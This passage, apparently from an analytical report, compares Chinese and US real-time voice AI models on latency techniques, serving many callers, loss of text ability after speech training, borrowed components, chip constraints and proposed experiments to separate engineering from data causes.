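Similarly, Qwen2.5-Omni was slow to turn speech tokens into sound because the network doing the conversion looked one block ahead. Qwen3-Omni's version uses only earlier tokens. StepFun's *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* describes the same choice.

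StepFun's system in *Step-Audio* responds faster by preparing replies during the user's pauses, but this takes extra computing. It uses only about 40% of these early replies, so it starts about 2.5 (1 / 0.4) for each one that users hear.

Speculative decoding sounds similar but works on single tokens. A small extra part of the model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. According to the *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, StepFun's speech recogniser proposes six tokens at a time and keeps five on average, with almost no change in its error rate. It transcribes a 30-second clip in 0.16 seconds. The method would probably speed up conversation less, because a recording largely determines its transcript, while a reply could continue in many ways.

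Quantization stores a model's parameters as numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 shrinks a 30-billion-parameter model from 60 gigabytes to 30. The chip then has less to read for each token, though the model may lose some accuracy. ByteDance Seed used both quantization and speculative decoding in Seeduplex. The reductions in delay it reported also include the effect of the full-duplex design, so the gain from each technique is unknown.

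To handle interruptions, Alibaba gave Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime an extra model that detects whether someone is talking to the assistant. This model uses the sound, the meaning of the words and the speaker's voice, according to 智东西's *阿里发实时语音交互模型！毫秒级响应不降智，还能边听边打断* (2026), a Chinese news report. Developers can also upload a sample of one person's voice so the assistant listens only to that person. The report gives no figure for how much this helps.

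### Serving many callers at once

Alibaba made its clearest progress in handling several callers on one system. The table gives its theoretical times to the first sound, in milliseconds:

| Callers | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen3.5-Omni, smaller version | Qwen3.5-Omni, larger version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 234 | 235 | 435 |
| 4 | 728 | 298 | 619 |
| 6 | 1,172 | – | – |
| 8 | – | 352 | 955 |

The smaller Qwen3.5-Omni is no faster than Qwen3-Omni with one caller, but takes less than half as long with four. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* credits the improvement to a design that reads less from memory during long recordings and puts text and speech in a single stream. Alibaba didn't name the hardware for either model, so better chips could explain part of the improvement.

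Other problems appear only with real callers. Uberti and Malkani report that running GPT-Live silently on real ChatGPT calls exposed problems that short tests had rarely shown. A supporting part of the system reached its limit sooner than load tests had predicted, and delays piled up. Long calls strained the memory, and ordinary disconnections revealed faults in how the system ended calls.

OpenAI also cut the network round trips needed to start a call from six to one. If each takes 100 milliseconds, the user can start talking half a second sooner. *How OpenAI delivers low-latency voice AI at scale* (Zhang and McDonald, 2026) describes an earlier change to the network, in which OpenAI placed relays around the world so that a caller's voice has a shorter trip over the public internet. Each relay reads a short code in the call's first packet and forwards the call to the server that is handling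 it. Zhang and McDonald don't say how much time this saved.

ByteDance reports fixing similar problems in Seeduplex, including sudden delays and stuttering sound. These accounts are good evidence that building live voice takes months of work that tests on recordings don't measure. They don't show that Chinese companies were slower at this work, and ByteDance released full-duplex voice before OpenAI did.

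### What speech training does to a model's text ability

Slow service can't explain the 12-month lag on VoiceBench, because the benchmark doesn't penalize late answers. The lag may exist because adding speech made the models worse at things their text models could already do.

| Test (scores in %) | Text model | Omni-modal model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Omni** | | | |
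| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 56.3 | 47.0 | −9.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 84.8 | 78.7 | −6.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.6 | 88.7 | −2.9 |
| **Qwen3.5 Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni Plus** | | | |
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 86.8 | 85.9 | −0.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 85.9 | 83.9 | −2.0 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 62.0 | 57.0 | −5.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 51.1 | 52.6 | +1.5 |

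Alibaba added images and video as well as sound, so speech may not have caused the whole loss. The loss was mostly smaller in Qwen3.5-Omni, which also did far better on VoiceBench than Qwen2.5-Omni. That fits the explanation, but the newer model is also much larger and started from a better text model.

The loss can occur because text and speech share the same parameters. New audio parts start with random values and make large errors, and correcting those errors can overwrite what the language model has learned. StepFun limited this in StepAudio 3 Gen by adding audio in four stages:

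1. It kept the language model fixed and trained only the parts that feed sound into it.
2. It unfroze the language model and taught it to understand audio, with ordinary text making up half the training.
3. It added speech generation. A small network learned to fill in the acoustic detail, but its corrections did not yet reach the language model.
4. Once the small network worked well, StepFun let those corrections through, in small steps.

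The resulting model scored 69.2% on MMLU and 45.1% on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. A model with simpler training scored 65.0% and 36.6%, but it also lacked one of the new audio parts, so the difference may not be due entirely to the order of training. StepFun didn't report the original text model's scores, so it is unclear how much ability the new model still lost.

Alibaba also keeps the language model fixed at the start of training, and it mixes text with other data from early on. For Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime, it used four teacher models that specialised in conversation, general questions, using tools and understanding sound. According to 智东西, a text model corrected the voice model's answers during training.

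### Borrowed parts, chips and priorities

A developer can also catch up faster by using parts that others have published. Qwen2.5-Omni's audio encoder started from OpenAI's Whisper. Qwen3-Omni's vision encoder started from Google's SigLIP2, which belongs to the same family as CLIP, OpenAI's method of training an encoder to match pictures with captions. StepFun borrowed from another Chinese company, building Step-Audio's two speech tokenizers on Alibaba's Paraformer and CosyVoice.

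Good vision encoders were public before GPT-4V, but nobody had published a speech generator that could match GPT-4o's. Voice could therefore have taken longer than vision even if the teams were equally skilled. Moshi came closest, and Kyutai released its parameters about 19 months before Seeduplex. StepFun discussed Moshi only as earlier work and noted that it was difficult to preserve language ability in designs like it.

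A shortage of chips probably didn't hold up StepFun's training for long. StepFun used thousands of Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and got 35% of their theoretical speed. The first two stages of Step-Audio's training covered 2 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. If each chip can do 990 trillion operations a second, 2,000 of them would need

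6 × 130 billion × 2 trillion / (2,000 × 0.35 × 990 trillion) ≈ 2.25 million seconds

or 26 days. This leaves out the third stage, failed runs and the original text model. A shortage could matter more once people start calling. Putting six callers on a machine instead of one added almost a second to Qwen3-Omni's delay, so a company that is short of chips can seem to have poor software.

A missing feature may only mean that the company built something else first. OpenAI launched GPT-Live without live video, even though Advanced Voice Mode already had it. Developers got access to GPT-Live 64 days after ChatGPT users. Alibaba offered Qwen3.5-Omni to developers through an API, while ByteDance built its voice models into a consumer app. A company with its own app has more reason to perfect voice calls, which may explain part of ByteDance's lead over Alibaba.

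### Evidence that would separate engineering from data

| Test | Result if engineering is the cause | Result if data is the cause | Existing evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the same model on a faster, steadier system | calls improve a lot | calls improve little | Seeduplex and GPT-Live changed the model and the system together |
| Train the same model on more real conversations | timing improves little | timing improves a lot | no published comparison for these models |
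| Ask a model whether a recorded speaker has finished, with no time limit | it answers correctly but still interrupts in live calls | it often answers wrongly | no published comparison for these models |
| Add callers to the same machine | delays grow enough to spoil calls | delays matter little | Alibaba measured the delay but not how people rated the calls |

The experiment with the crying caller comes close to the third test, because Qwen3.5 Omni Plus could recognise distress but didn't act on it. OpenAI's and Google's systems had the same fault, so it can't explain why Chinese models were behind.

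Anyone with enough hardware could run the first test on Qwen3-Omni, because Alibaba released its parameters. One copy would have a nearby machine to itself, and the other would share a distant machine with five other callers. People would rate calls to both, and to a US model, without knowing which was which. If the two copies' ratings differed as much as Qwen's and the US model's did, engineering could be enough to explain the gap. To test the data explanation, researchers could train one copy on synthetic conversations and another on the same number of hours of real ones, then run both on the same system.
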